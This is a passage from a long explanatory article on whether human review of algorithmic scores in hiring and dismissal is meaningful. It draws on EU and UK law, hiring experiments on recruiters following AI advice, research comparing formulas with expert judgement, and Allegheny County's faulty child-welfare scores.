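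If the payroll clerk's manager uses her "high risk" label only to invite her to a career talk, the label has no significant effect on her. If the company always selects flagged employees when it cuts posts, the score resembles SCHUFA's. In the earlier hypothetical experiment, 70 of 100 managers who saw the label refused to promote her. Losing a promotion could well be significant enough, since the authorities' guidelines mention decisions that deny someone an employment opportunity. It is less clear that refusals by 70 in 100 managers would count as drawing strongly on the score, because the German court had found refusal in almost all cases. Missing one training course may not be significant enough, even if the decision rested entirely on the label.

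The test is easier to apply to a performance score when specific penalties follow from it. In the EU, an employer with a process like the one in Amazon's Baltimore letter would have trouble arguing that it did not draw strongly on the score. Houston's scores would be a harder case. The district cited them in some dismissal letters, but their average influence on who left was weak. Article 22 concerns the decision about one person, so a weak average influence would not necessarily defeat that person's claim.

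*SCHUFA* is also difficult to apply inside one company. The ruling concerns a score that goes to a "third party", and the GDPR's definition of that term excludes people who handle data under the employer's direct authority. This would normally exclude a manager who receives a score from the personnel department. Buying the software from a supplier may not change this, since a supplier that only processes data on the employer's instructions is not a third party either.

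The Court's concern about explanations is also weaker here. The employer is responsible for both the score and the manager's decision, so the employee knows whom to ask. However, Article 22 does not mention third parties, and an employer could evade it just as easily by splitting the work between two departments as between two companies. The judgment does not settle whether a score that stays inside the company can be a decision in its own right.

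The employee could still use the argument that succeeded against Uber, that the manager's involvement was only symbolic. But the two tests can give different answers. Suppose a manager reads every file carefully and agrees with a well-tested performance score in 97 of 100 cases. The Amsterdam court's approach favours the employer, because it can show that the review was real, while the *SCHUFA* approach might favour the employee, because the outcome almost always follows the score. It is unclear whether careful review makes the final decision a human one when the reviewer nearly always agrees with the score.

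### New rights for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, avoids much of this argument by covering decisions that software supports as well as those it makes. The directive applies to digital labour platforms such as Uber, including their dealings with self-employed workers. It does not cover an ordinary employer that buys a flight-risk tool.

Article 10 requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. The rule covers suspensions, so a platform could no longer let software block a driver and leave the human decision for later. Article 10 does not specify how much the person must do before deciding, but it requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions.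 Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise these people for doing this work. Similar protection in Houston could have helped principals whose ratings of teachers disagreed with the district's scores.

At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate, with workers' representatives involved, how decisions that their systems take or support affect workers. If an evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it.

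Article 11 gives workers a right to a written or spoken explanation and to a contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons. For the most serious decisions, including suspending or closing an account and refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. A message saying only that an account is closed for fraud, like the ones three of the Amsterdam drivers received, would hardly meet this requirement.

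The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must give a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it without delay and within two weeks of adopting the decision, or offer adequate compensation if correction is impossible. Read literally, these rules can make the correction due before the reply. If a platform closes an account on 1 March and the driver asks for a review on 10 March, the reply is due by 24 March but the correction is due by 15 March. National laws could make the sequence clearer.

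Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Until a state does so, a driver there generally cannot rely on the directive in a claim against a private platform. James Farrar, ADCU's general secretary, said in 2023 that the proposed directive would be "a pointless paper tiger" unless governments became serious about enforcement.

### The AI Act's oversight duties

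The AI Act will give ordinary employers oversight duties, and its ban on inferring emotions already applies. The Act treats many employment systems as high-risk, including AI systems for decisions about promotion, dismissal and terms of work, and those that monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour at work. The duties for these systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

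A performance score clearly fits this description if AI produces it. A flight-risk score is less certain to fit, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose and a supplier may say its product is only for retaining staff. That claim would be harder to defend if the supplier's instructions suggested using the score to decide who gets a raise.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

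These duties mainly concern people's ability to intervene, and neither article requires a manager to examine each case afresh. An employer could train its managers, give them a way to reject the score and still find that nobody uses it. Proof of these measures would not show what the reviewers actually did, which is what the Amsterdam court asked about.

Metikoš pointed out in June 2023 that the proposed Act gave affected people no right to an explanation. Article 86 of the final Act narrows that gap by giving them a right to an explanation of how a high-risk system contributed to a decision that significantly affected them, and of the decision's main elements. The decision need not be fully automated, so someone in driver 3's position could use this right even after an interview. Because the right depends on the high-risk classification, it will probably have little practical effect before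 December 2027.

### The British definition

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now based solely on automated processing if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This puts into law the idea behind the European guidelines that token human involvement does not count. The Act does not define how much involvement is meaningful, but anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. That could help an employee whose manager had little information besides a score.

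The Act is also more permissive than the EU rule. For most personal data, a company no longer needs one of the old exceptions to make a significant decision by software alone. It must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health information, which could affect a flight-risk model that counts sick leave.

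Ministers can also specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful. For example, they could require a reviewer to have seen the evidence behind a score, or accept a brief check as enough in some cases.

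## Two experiments on recruiters and AI recommendations

A reviewer may follow a score even after seeing the evidence behind it. Two hiring experiments measured how often this happens by giving comparable people different advice about comparable candidates. One studied members of the public and the other professional recruiters.

### Biased advice about equally good candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for job interviews. They found the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so few were probably professional recruiters.

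In each scenario, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three candidates. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to catch inattentive participants. An attentive participant therefore had to pick two candidates from one racial group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got two places.

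All the candidates were men, and their names and membership of student and ethnic associations signalled their race. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and another 40 people rated them so that the researchers could pick four of about equal quality for each job. Half of the sixteen jobs were well paid, such as construction manager, and half were badly paid, such as housekeeper.

The researchers simulated the AI advice so they could control its bias. Participants saw no advice in their first scenario. In the other three, shown in random order, the advice was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group, while severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased advice either favoured White candidates as often as three real language models had in a separate test, or favoured the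 other group at the same rate.

The table gives the estimated share of choices in which White candidates got two of the three places.

| Advice | Well-paid jobs | Badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Both White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Both non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

With no advice or neutral advice, participants did not significantly favour either group. With severely biased advice, they favoured the recommended group up to 90 per cent of the time. With moderately biased advice, they favoured the recommended group almost exactly as often as the advice did. In the well-paid jobs, when advice in line with racial stereotypes favoured White candidates 74 per cent of the time, participants favoured them 75 per cent of the time.

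This design comes close to the changed-score test. The influence of the severe advice was 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81 for the well-paid jobs and 0.85 − 0.14 = 0.71 for the others. But the four candidates were about equally good, so the résumés gave participants little reason to disagree with the advice, and following it did not mean choosing a worse candidate. The values therefore show how much advice can sway a close choice, but not that it would lead participants to reject a candidate who was clearly better than the rest.

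Wilson and colleagues also had to discard a third of their data. Of 2,300 scenarios, they dropped 345 because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate and 429 because of an error in how often the advice recommended each group. The remaining 1,526 scenarios are still a large number for this kind of study.

Participants who thought little of the advice followed it too. In the well-paid jobs, when the advice recommended both non-White candidates, those who rated it as poor were 44.6 per cent less likely to favour White candidates than when there was no advice. People who called the advice unimportant mostly resisted severe bias that matched racial stereotypes, and their choices changed by only 4 per cent on average. When equally severe bias went against the stereotypes, their choices changed by 49.3 per cent. They may have recognised only the familiar prejudice. This part of the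 analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason for caution when a manager testifies that they gave a score little weight.

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and others took it afterwards. In this test, people sort words and pictures into categories as fast as they can, and their reaction times indicate which ideas they associate. Those who took it first were up to 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the racial stereotype of the job. The result is attractive because employers already use these tests in training, but it is tentative. The order of the tasks had a significant effect that depended on the type of job, but none of the comparisons between individual conditions was significant. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices either. If the test helped, it may have done so by reminding participants to think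 about stereotypes.

### Whether better advice makes recruiters less careful

Reviewers may also pay less attention as the advice gets better. Economists had suggested this in theory by 2020, and the best-known evidence comes from Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters on a freelance platform, at an average of about $40 an hour, and had each of them assess 44 résumés for a software engineering job. They could earn a bonus of up to $20, depending on their accuracy.

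He needed to know which decisions were right, so he built the résumés from an OECD survey that had tested adults' skills. Recruiters had to judge only mathematical ability and could invite as many candidates as they liked. A decision counted as correct if the recruiter invited someone whose test score was above a set level, or turned down someone below it.

Recruiters were randomly assigned either no tool or one of three. Software engineers had built two of the tools in an earlier experiment. One was right for about 75 per cent of candidates and the other for about 85 per cent. The third always gave the correct answer. Recruiters were told how accurate their tool was. They practised on twelve résumés, with feedback after each, before assessing the 32 that counted.

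Each result below for recruiters with a tool is the average for recruiters without one plus the tool's estimated effect. The results exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Tool | Recruiters followed it | Correct decisions | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Practically perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

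Recruiters with the 75 per cent tool went against its advice more often than those with the 85 per cent tool, and spent about 50 per cent longer on each résumé. This is good evidence that they were warier. They did not open significantly more sections of the résumés, though, so they may have spent the extra time thinking rather than gathering facts.

The evidence on the quality of decisions is much weaker. The two groups differed by one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about half the time if the tools had the same effect. Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point scale that gave more credit for confident correct answers. The group with the weaker tool scored higher, 7.37 against 7.16, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Most of this advantage came from the more experienced recruiters. He writes that recruiters learned to work better with the weaker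 tool, but its benefit was about the same for the first sixteen scored résumés as for the last sixteen.

Retellings have made the finding sound firmer than it is. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary from Harvard's HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, calls the results "clear and striking". Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* claims that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In the paper, the recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better, though not significantly.

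The 2022 working paper seems to be the latest version of the study. The institute's summary still cites it, and so does *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an article on teamwork and generative AI in the journal *Organization Science*.

### Would the tool have done better alone?

The economist Jason Collins (not the Collins who surveyed Houston's teachers) draws a different lesson from the same table in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). Recruiters were about 74 or 75 per cent accurate with either tool, but they would have reached 85 per cent with the better tool if they had accepted every recommendation. Collins concludes that they relied on it too little, and that people should be taken out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

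Recruiters with the 85 per cent tool departed from its advice in 26 of every 100 cases. To finish at 74.4 per cent correct, they must have corrected just under 8 of its mistakes and reversed just over 18 of its correct recommendations, which accounts for the ten-point loss. An employer that saw only the 26 per cent override rate might have taken it as a sign of healthy scrutiny.

The same calculation gives an odd result for the weaker tool. Recruiters using it overrode its advice in 47 of every 100 cases and were about as accurate as the tool, so roughly half of their overrides must have been right. They would then have caught nearly 24 of the tool's 25 mistakes, which is hard to believe of people who got 28 cases in 100 wrong without help. One of the reported figures may be wrong, or the tool may have erred mainly on candidates whom people find easy to judge.

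Jason Collins also objects to the wording of the instructions. Recruiters with the better tool read that it had performed "very well", that the company was "very pleased" and that it had made "a few" mistakes. Recruiters with the other tool read "well", "pleased" and "some". The stated accuracy changed at the same time, so nobody can tell which difference made recruiters more careful. He suspects the words mattered more than the percentages. If so, an employer could keep the better tool and describe it less enthusiastically. He proposes a new experiment that mixes the phrases, and expects the effect on time to hold up better than the effect on accuracy.

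His case for removing the recruiters is strong for this task, but the task suited the software. The job depended on one ability that a test had already measured, and recruiters were told to ignore everything else, including signs that a candidate would be a good colleague. Employers seldom have such a measure, so they seldom know that a tool is 85 per cent accurate at judging what they care about. Companies that let managers overrule a hiring test provide evidence from real jobs.

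### When a reviewer should bother to check

Dell’Acqua gives a mathematical model of how a better tool could lead to more mistakes. A candidate is either good or bad, and p is the share of good ones. The tool gives each candidate a signal s between 0 and 1, with higher values pointing to a good candidate. Its precision is a. At a = 1 the signal is pure noise, and as a rises the signal gets closer to the truth. From the signal, the reviewer works out the posterior, which is the probability that this candidate is good:

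P(good | s) = p × s^(a−1) / (p × s^(a−1) + (1 − p) × (1 − s)^(a−1))

The reviewer can then go with the likelier answer or check the candidate. A correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer, a wrong one is worth nothing, and checking subtracts C. In the model, a check always reveals the correct decision, so a reviewer who checks ends up with 1 − C. One who doesn't check is right with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is larger, where P is the posterior. Checking is therefore better only when P lies between C and 1 − C.

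With p = 0.5 and C = 0.1, the reviewer checks whenever the posterior is between 10 and 90 per cent. At a = 2, the posterior equals the signal and all signals are equally common, so 20 per cent of cases go unchecked. The tool is wrong in 5 per cent of these on average, so the joint error of tool and reviewer is 0.20 × 0.05 = 1.0 per cent. At a = 3, the posterior is below 10 per cent for any signal under 0.25 and above 90 per cent for any signal over 0.75, so the share of unchecked cases rises to 59 per cent.

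| Precision (a) | Tool's own error | Cases unchecked | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 59% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 90% | 0.7% |

Between a = 2 and a = 3, the tool's own error halves but the joint error rises by more than half. It is rational for the reviewer to check less with the better tool, because most checks would find nothing and each still takes effort. A reviewer who underrates the tool will check more often, which in this model can only reduce mistakes.

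The result depends heavily on the assumption that checking is perfect. If a check gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, and the reviewer allows for this when deciding whether to check, the joint error is 5.0 per cent with a useless tool, about 5.8 per cent at a = 2 and 4.2 per cent at a = 3. A slightly informative tool still increases the error, but moving from a = 2 to a = 3 now reduces it. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that imperfect checking would change the shape of the curve, and says he assumed perfect checking for simplicity.

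The model assumes that every check ends in the right answer, so a reviewer can only improve on the tool. In his experiment, however, recruiters with the 85 per cent tool did worse than the tool would have done alone. The model can therefore explain why they spent less time on each résumé than recruiters with the weaker tool, but not why their overrides did harm.

### How recruiters use AI at work

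Both experiments gave people a finished recommendation, but at work AI can shape a decision well before anyone makes a recommendation. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025 about their use of generative AI such as ChatGPT. Most said that they alone made the hiring decisions, yet many used AI to write the job description, interview questions and scoring guide, and then to summarise what each candidate had said.

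One senior recruiter used an AI agent that screened applicants and passed about 15 per cent of them. She said she could "almost blindly" move those applicants on to an interview. She still felt in control, because she gave the agent its instructions and remained responsible for the outcome. But responsibility is different from control, since she could be answerable for a rejection she never looked at. Another recruiter pasted AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager. Full transcripts were available, but he said people very rarely opened them.

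A recruitment director said his team had used an AI-written scoring guide without reviewing it. Nobody noticed that item seven didn't belong until they were using the guide to rank candidates. An override rate would not have revealed the problem.

Several recruiters had little say in whether to use AI. One said that using it more was a company goal for the following year. A junior recruiter worried about being unable to do her job without ChatGPT. If people lose practice at assessing candidates themselves, they will get worse at checking the AI's work, which is the reason to keep them involved. Surati and colleagues rely on what recruiters remembered and chose to tell. They approached 560 people to find most of their interviewees, so those who agreed may not be typical. Interviews also can't show how many hiring decisions AI changed.

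Evidence from Denmark is more favourable to human review. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 candidate searches at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software offered the recruiter a list of 100 candidates. The recruiter could look through the list or ignore it, and could search the CV database by hand either way.

They compared how likely women and men with a CV online were to be chosen. A ratio of 1 would mean equal chances. The ratio was 0.70 for the software's top recommendations alone, 0.81 for the candidates recruiters contacted when they ignored the list, and 0.85 for those they contacted when they looked at the list first. The ratio also rose with each stage of scrutiny, from candidates whose CVs recruiters saw on screen, to those whose CVs they opened, to those they contacted.

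The recruiters at Jobindex partly corrected a bias that the participants in the American experiment passed on. Their working conditions may explain some of the difference. They looked at over 100 CVs per vacancy on average and could search for others, whereas Wilson and colleagues gave participants five CVs and four minutes. Jobindex also hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters.

The Danish comparison also has weaknesses. Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly according to how hard the vacancy looked, so the two sets of vacancies may differ in other ways. Kaya and Bogers inferred many candidates' gender from their first names, although the pattern held among those who had stated their gender. An even balance of men and women also does not show that recruiters found the best people, and Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired.

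*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, lists four arrangements that a good experiment should compare: a person alone, a person with a bare prediction, a person with a prediction linked to its evidence, and a system that withholds advice or requests more information when its prediction is uncertain. Dell'Acqua and Wilson's team compared only people alone with people who saw a recommendation, so their results do not show how reviewers would behave if the software pointed them to the evidence or indicated uncertainty. The review also mentions a randomised trial of AI voice interviews in which recruiters made the hiring decisions. The trial tracked job offers, retention and productivity.

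### From hiring to dismissal

None of this research covers dismissals, so any lesson for them is an inference. It is safest where the task is similar, as when a manager has to cut two posts from a team of ten. The manager must choose a fixed number of people, often from colleagues of similar merit and against a deadline. The participants who picked three candidates in four minutes faced much the same problem, and a score would probably strongly influence the manager's choice. The gap between what recruiters say about their control and what they do could also appear among managers, particularly if software writes the appraisal summary they read.

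Jason Collins's argument for letting the tool decide applies poorly to dismissals, because few employees deserve to lose their jobs. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 do, and that a tool judges 85 per cent of people correctly in both groups. It will flag about 43 of the 50 and about 143 of the other 950. Fewer than one in four of the people flagged would deserve dismissal, so an employer that followed every recommendation would mostly dismiss the wrong people. Employers also have no equivalent of the maths test for checking afterwards which dismissals were right.

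Managers know things about their staff that a recruiter cannot get from a résumé. At Amazon, a supervisor could find out that a scanner had broken. This knowledge makes a manager's check more valuable, but it also lets personal dislikes influence the check. Hiding names, as Jobindex does, would not stop managers from recognising people they work with every day.

Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do and who bears it. In the model, moving from a = 2 to a = 3 cuts the number of checks per 100 cases from 80 to 41 and adds about half a mistake. A reviewer who considers ten checks as bad as one mistake gains from this, but the person wrongly rejected does not. If a wrongful dismissal were five times as bad for the manager as an ordinary mistake, with C still at 0.1, the manager would accept a recommendation to dismiss without checking only when the risk of error was below 2 per cent. A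 manager who faces no consequences for a wrongful dismissal has no reason in the model to check at all. Houston judged its principals partly on how many low-scoring teachers left, which gave them a reason to be less careful.

Unlike most rejected candidates, an employee usually knows about the decision and can contest it. A challenge gives the employer another chance to find mistakes its managers missed, provided that whoever hears it does not simply follow the same score.

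## Managers who overruled a hiring test

A manager who can overrule a score can correct its mistakes, but can also reject a sound recommendation and make a bad decision. The case for letting the score decide rests on that second risk. A formula gives two identical files the same result, whereas a manager may favour a friend or overrate a confident talker. An employer can also check a formula against later results and improve it, which is hard to do with a hunch. Jason Collins used an experiment to argue for taking people out of simple prediction tasks, and some evidence from real jobs supports the same conclusion.

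*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that gave their hiring managers a test score for every applicant and left them free to ignore it. Managers who more often ignored the score made worse hires.

### What the test added

The jobs were low-skilled service work. The researchers could not name the exact job but compared it to data entry, marking standardised exams and answering calls. Each employee worked alone on one main task. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, although the firms paid for the first weeks of training. Because turnover was expensive, the researchers judged hires mainly by job tenure, the time a worker stayed.

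Applicants took a 30-to-60-minute online test on computer skills, personality, reasoning and situations they might face at work. The supplier had compared earlier applicants' answers with how they later did in the job, and it used the patterns it found to label 48 per cent of applicants green (high potential), 32 per cent yellow and 20 per cent red.

The firms introduced the test location by location, which made a fair comparison possible. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. Among workers who had left, those hired before the test had stayed 252 days on average and those hired afterwards only 116, mainly because the earlier group had had time for longer stays. Hoffman and colleagues adjusted for the month of hiring and for lasting differences between locations. If average tenure rises from 100 to 120 days at a location that adopts the test, and from 100 to 105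 days over the same months at one that doesn't, the test's estimated effect is the 20-day rise minus the 5-day rise, or 15 days.

NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary of the 2015 version of the study, gives the usual figure for the gain in tenure, about 15 per cent. In a later revision, the gain is about 14 per cent for workers who had already left, and just over 25 per cent when the calculation also allows for those still employed. Under either method, the test gave the firms useful information that their managers had been missing.

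### Counting exceptions

An exception occurs when a manager hires a yellow applicant while a green one goes without a job, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one does. Counting exceptions alone would be unfair to managers with few green applicants, so the researchers divided the count by the highest number possible in that pool:

exception rate = (Y × g + R × (g + y)) / maximum possible

Y and R are the numbers of yellow and red applicants the manager hired, and g and y are the numbers of green and yellow applicants the manager did not hire. In the hypothetical pool below, five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs.

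| Manager hires | Exceptions | Exception rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 green | 0 | 0% |
| 2 green, 1 yellow | 3 | 16% |
| 1 green, 1 yellow, 1 red | 10 | 53% |
| 1 yellow, 2 red | 19 | 100% |

The real pools were much larger, averaging 260 applicants, and the average exception rate was 22 per cent. The researchers averaged each manager's rate over all their pools and compared managers at the same location. They also adjusted for the number of applicants, the share hired, the mix of colours and local unemployment.

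Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly ten percentage points) hired people who stayed about 6 per cent less time, or about six days less on a typical stay of 99 days. Managers among the 10 per cent least inclined to make exceptions would get about 15 per cent longer tenure from their hires than those among the 10 per cent most inclined. Locations with many exceptions also gained less from the test. It raised tenure by about 26 per cent at an average location, but by only about 10 per cent at one with an exception rate one standard deviation higher.

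These results come from ordinary hiring, and the researchers did not randomly assign managers to follow or ignore the test. The data also include hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely.

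They also checked individual choices by following applicants whom a manager passed over one month and the firm hired later. If managers had good reasons for their exceptions, the people they chose first should have stayed longer. Instead, green applicants whom managers had passed over for a red one stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red hire, and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 12 per cent longer. The gap between passed-over greens and the yellows chosen ahead of them was about 4 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance. The case against overruling the test is therefore much clearer when managers chose red applicants than when they chose yellow ones.

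### When an override helps

Hoffman and colleagues explain why exceptions can be informative with a simple model of what a manager wants:

U = (1 − k) × a + k × b

Here a is how good the worker would be for the firm, b is anything else that attracts the manager, and k is the weight the manager gives to b. For example, b might be a shared hobby, or a firm handshake that the manager wrongly takes as a sign of diligence. The manager observes b accurately but can only roughly estimate a from the interview and the résumé.

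Managers may make many exceptions because they can judge applicants' quality well, or because they are prone to bias or error. A manager free of bias and error overrules the test only when they have real information, and those exceptions improve the firm's hires. When bias or error is strong, exceptions make the hires worse. In the data, more exceptions went with worse hires, which suggests that bias or error often outweighed whatever the managers knew. Managers may still have had some useful information, and some of their exceptions may have been right.

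When a tool gives a yes-or-no recommendation, each override either corrects a mistake or creates one, so overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. This is hard when the tool is good. If it is wrong in only 15 of 100 cases overall, it must be wrong in more than half of the cases that managers override. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study had a tool of about that accuracy and fell well short of this standard.

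### Formulas against experts since 1954

Psychologists were comparing expert judgement with formulas long before employers bought workforce analytics. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about 20 such comparisons, and the formula did at least as well as the expert in all of them. In the preface to a 1996 edition, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he counted 136 studies from many fields, of which no more than 5 per cent favoured the expert.

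Formulas typically have a modest advantage over human judgement. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average in studies of health and behaviour, and substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In many of the others, the two methods were about equally accurate, which still favours the formula if it is cheaper.

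The closest evidence on employment is a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. It pooled the results of earlier studies to compare formulas with experts who had roughly the same information about each person, and often more. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
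|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Student grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at gathering information but bad at combining it. An expert may weigh test results heavily for one candidate and work history for the next, usually without good reason. Even a formula that uses the expert's own average weights predicts better than the expert, because it applies them consistently. So an employer can use what managers know without letting them make the final decision. For example, a manager could rate each candidate's interview, and a formula could then give that rating the same weight for everyone.

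The gap is large, but the evidence for it is limited. The meta-analysis covers 25 samples from 17 studies, and nine of the samples concern job performance. Formulas tend to predict the data used to build them better than new data, and under the strictest correction for this, their advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes studied. Even a correlation of 0.44 leaves about four-fifths of the variation in performance unexplained. The studies measured performance largely by supervisors' ratings, so a formula could score well partly by predicting whom supervisors like.

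### People and AI together

Researchers after Meehl mostly compared a formula alone with an expert alone, but at work a manager usually sees the score before deciding. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision.

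On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where the AI was the stronger party. Where people were stronger, adding the AI usually improved on both. One team of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks, with AI that was equally accurate in the two shown here:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
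|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. If so, an employer shouldn't expect managers to catch the errors of a tool that predicts much better than they do. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

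But an employer can apply the standard of "whichever was better" only if it knows which one that is, and for dismissals it seldom does. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation. The relevant comparison is then with a person working alone, and the combination performs much better.

The average may have been disappointing because participants had little chance to discover when the AI went wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025; revised August 2026) later re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case, and a typical experiment had one session, 30 cases and no practice.

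Combinations of people and AI tended to outperform the better of the two alone when participants got such feedback, and to fall short when they did not, although neither result was clearly different from zero. The contrast was stronger when the AI also gave explanations. Combinations then did clearly worse without feedback and better with it, though only 24 of the 370 results involved both explanations and feedback. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways.

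The hiring managers at the 15 firms generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they may have learned little from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving such managers more information about how their hires turn out, or linking the managers' pay to those results. Feedback is harder to provide for dismissals. Managers can find out how long their hires stayed, but they never see how someone they dismissed would have done in the job.

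### Limits of the hiring result

Workers who stay longer are not necessarily better at the job. Some may stay because nobody else will hire them, and a manager might reasonably prefer someone brilliant who leaves after two months. Hoffman and colleagues checked this using output per hour, which they had for about a quarter of the hires, at six firms. Managers who made more exceptions did not get more productive workers, so they do not seem to have been trading tenure for output. But the test itself did not significantly raise output per hour. The study therefore supports following this test to reduce turnover, but provides much less evidence for using it to choose the most productive workers.

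The setting also favoured the test. Its supplier had built it for this kind of job and updated it as results arrived, and its colours predicted how long hires stayed. Managers would have far more mistakes to correct with a score as unstable as Houston's. Employees worked alone on one measurable task, so managers had little teamwork or leadership to judge. Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers' knowledge may matter more in skilled, complex jobs, and that tight limits on discretion could demoralise managers.

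Hoffman, Kahn and Li became more cautious. In 2015 they wrote that firms could improve their hires by limiting managers' discretion. In the abstract of the published article, they conclude only that managers often overrule the test because of bias or error, and "not only because they have superior private information".

An average is also a poor guide to individual cases in which the data are wrong. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 recommendations rest on faulty records. Managers correct all 10 but wrongly override 30 sound ones because of their own biases. A ban on overrides would cut the mistakes from 30 to 10, but all 10 people with faulty records would suffer for those errors. A rule that allowed overrides only for errors the manager can document would protect those 10 people and, if it worked perfectly, prevent the other 30 mistakes.

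### When the score itself was wrong

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to send for investigation, faced real data errors of this kind. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, using records of earlier welfare cases, criminal history and benefits. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool labelled the call "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

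The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong inputs, often zeros in place of the recorded values. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared staff decisions with both the score shown and the correct score.

This comparison is close to the reverse of the changed-score test, because the displayed score stays about the same while the facts of the case differ. If staff had blindly followed the displayed score, they would have investigated calls with similar scores equally often. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others. The investigators who visited the families also found more need for help in the first group, and accepted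 more than half of those cases for services, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls labelled "mandatory" and 57 per cent of those given that label by mistake. Below the highest band, an inflated score made no marked difference to how often they investigated. This result is less encouraging for employees, because someone wrongly marked as a poor performer is like a family whose score is too high. Call staff had good reason to be cautious about dropping a case, because a missed case of abuse can be far worse than an unnecessary visit. A manager who expected blame for keeping a poor performer might be similarly reluctant to clear an employee.

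De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the staff could still hear the call and open the original records, where the correct information remained, and that they had learned to assess cases before the tool existed. The staff may never have noticed the fault and may simply have judged each case on its file. New staff who had only worked with the score might do worse, but the study could not check this. The study also used the score the tool should have displayed as its benchmark, and that score can itself be wrong about a child.

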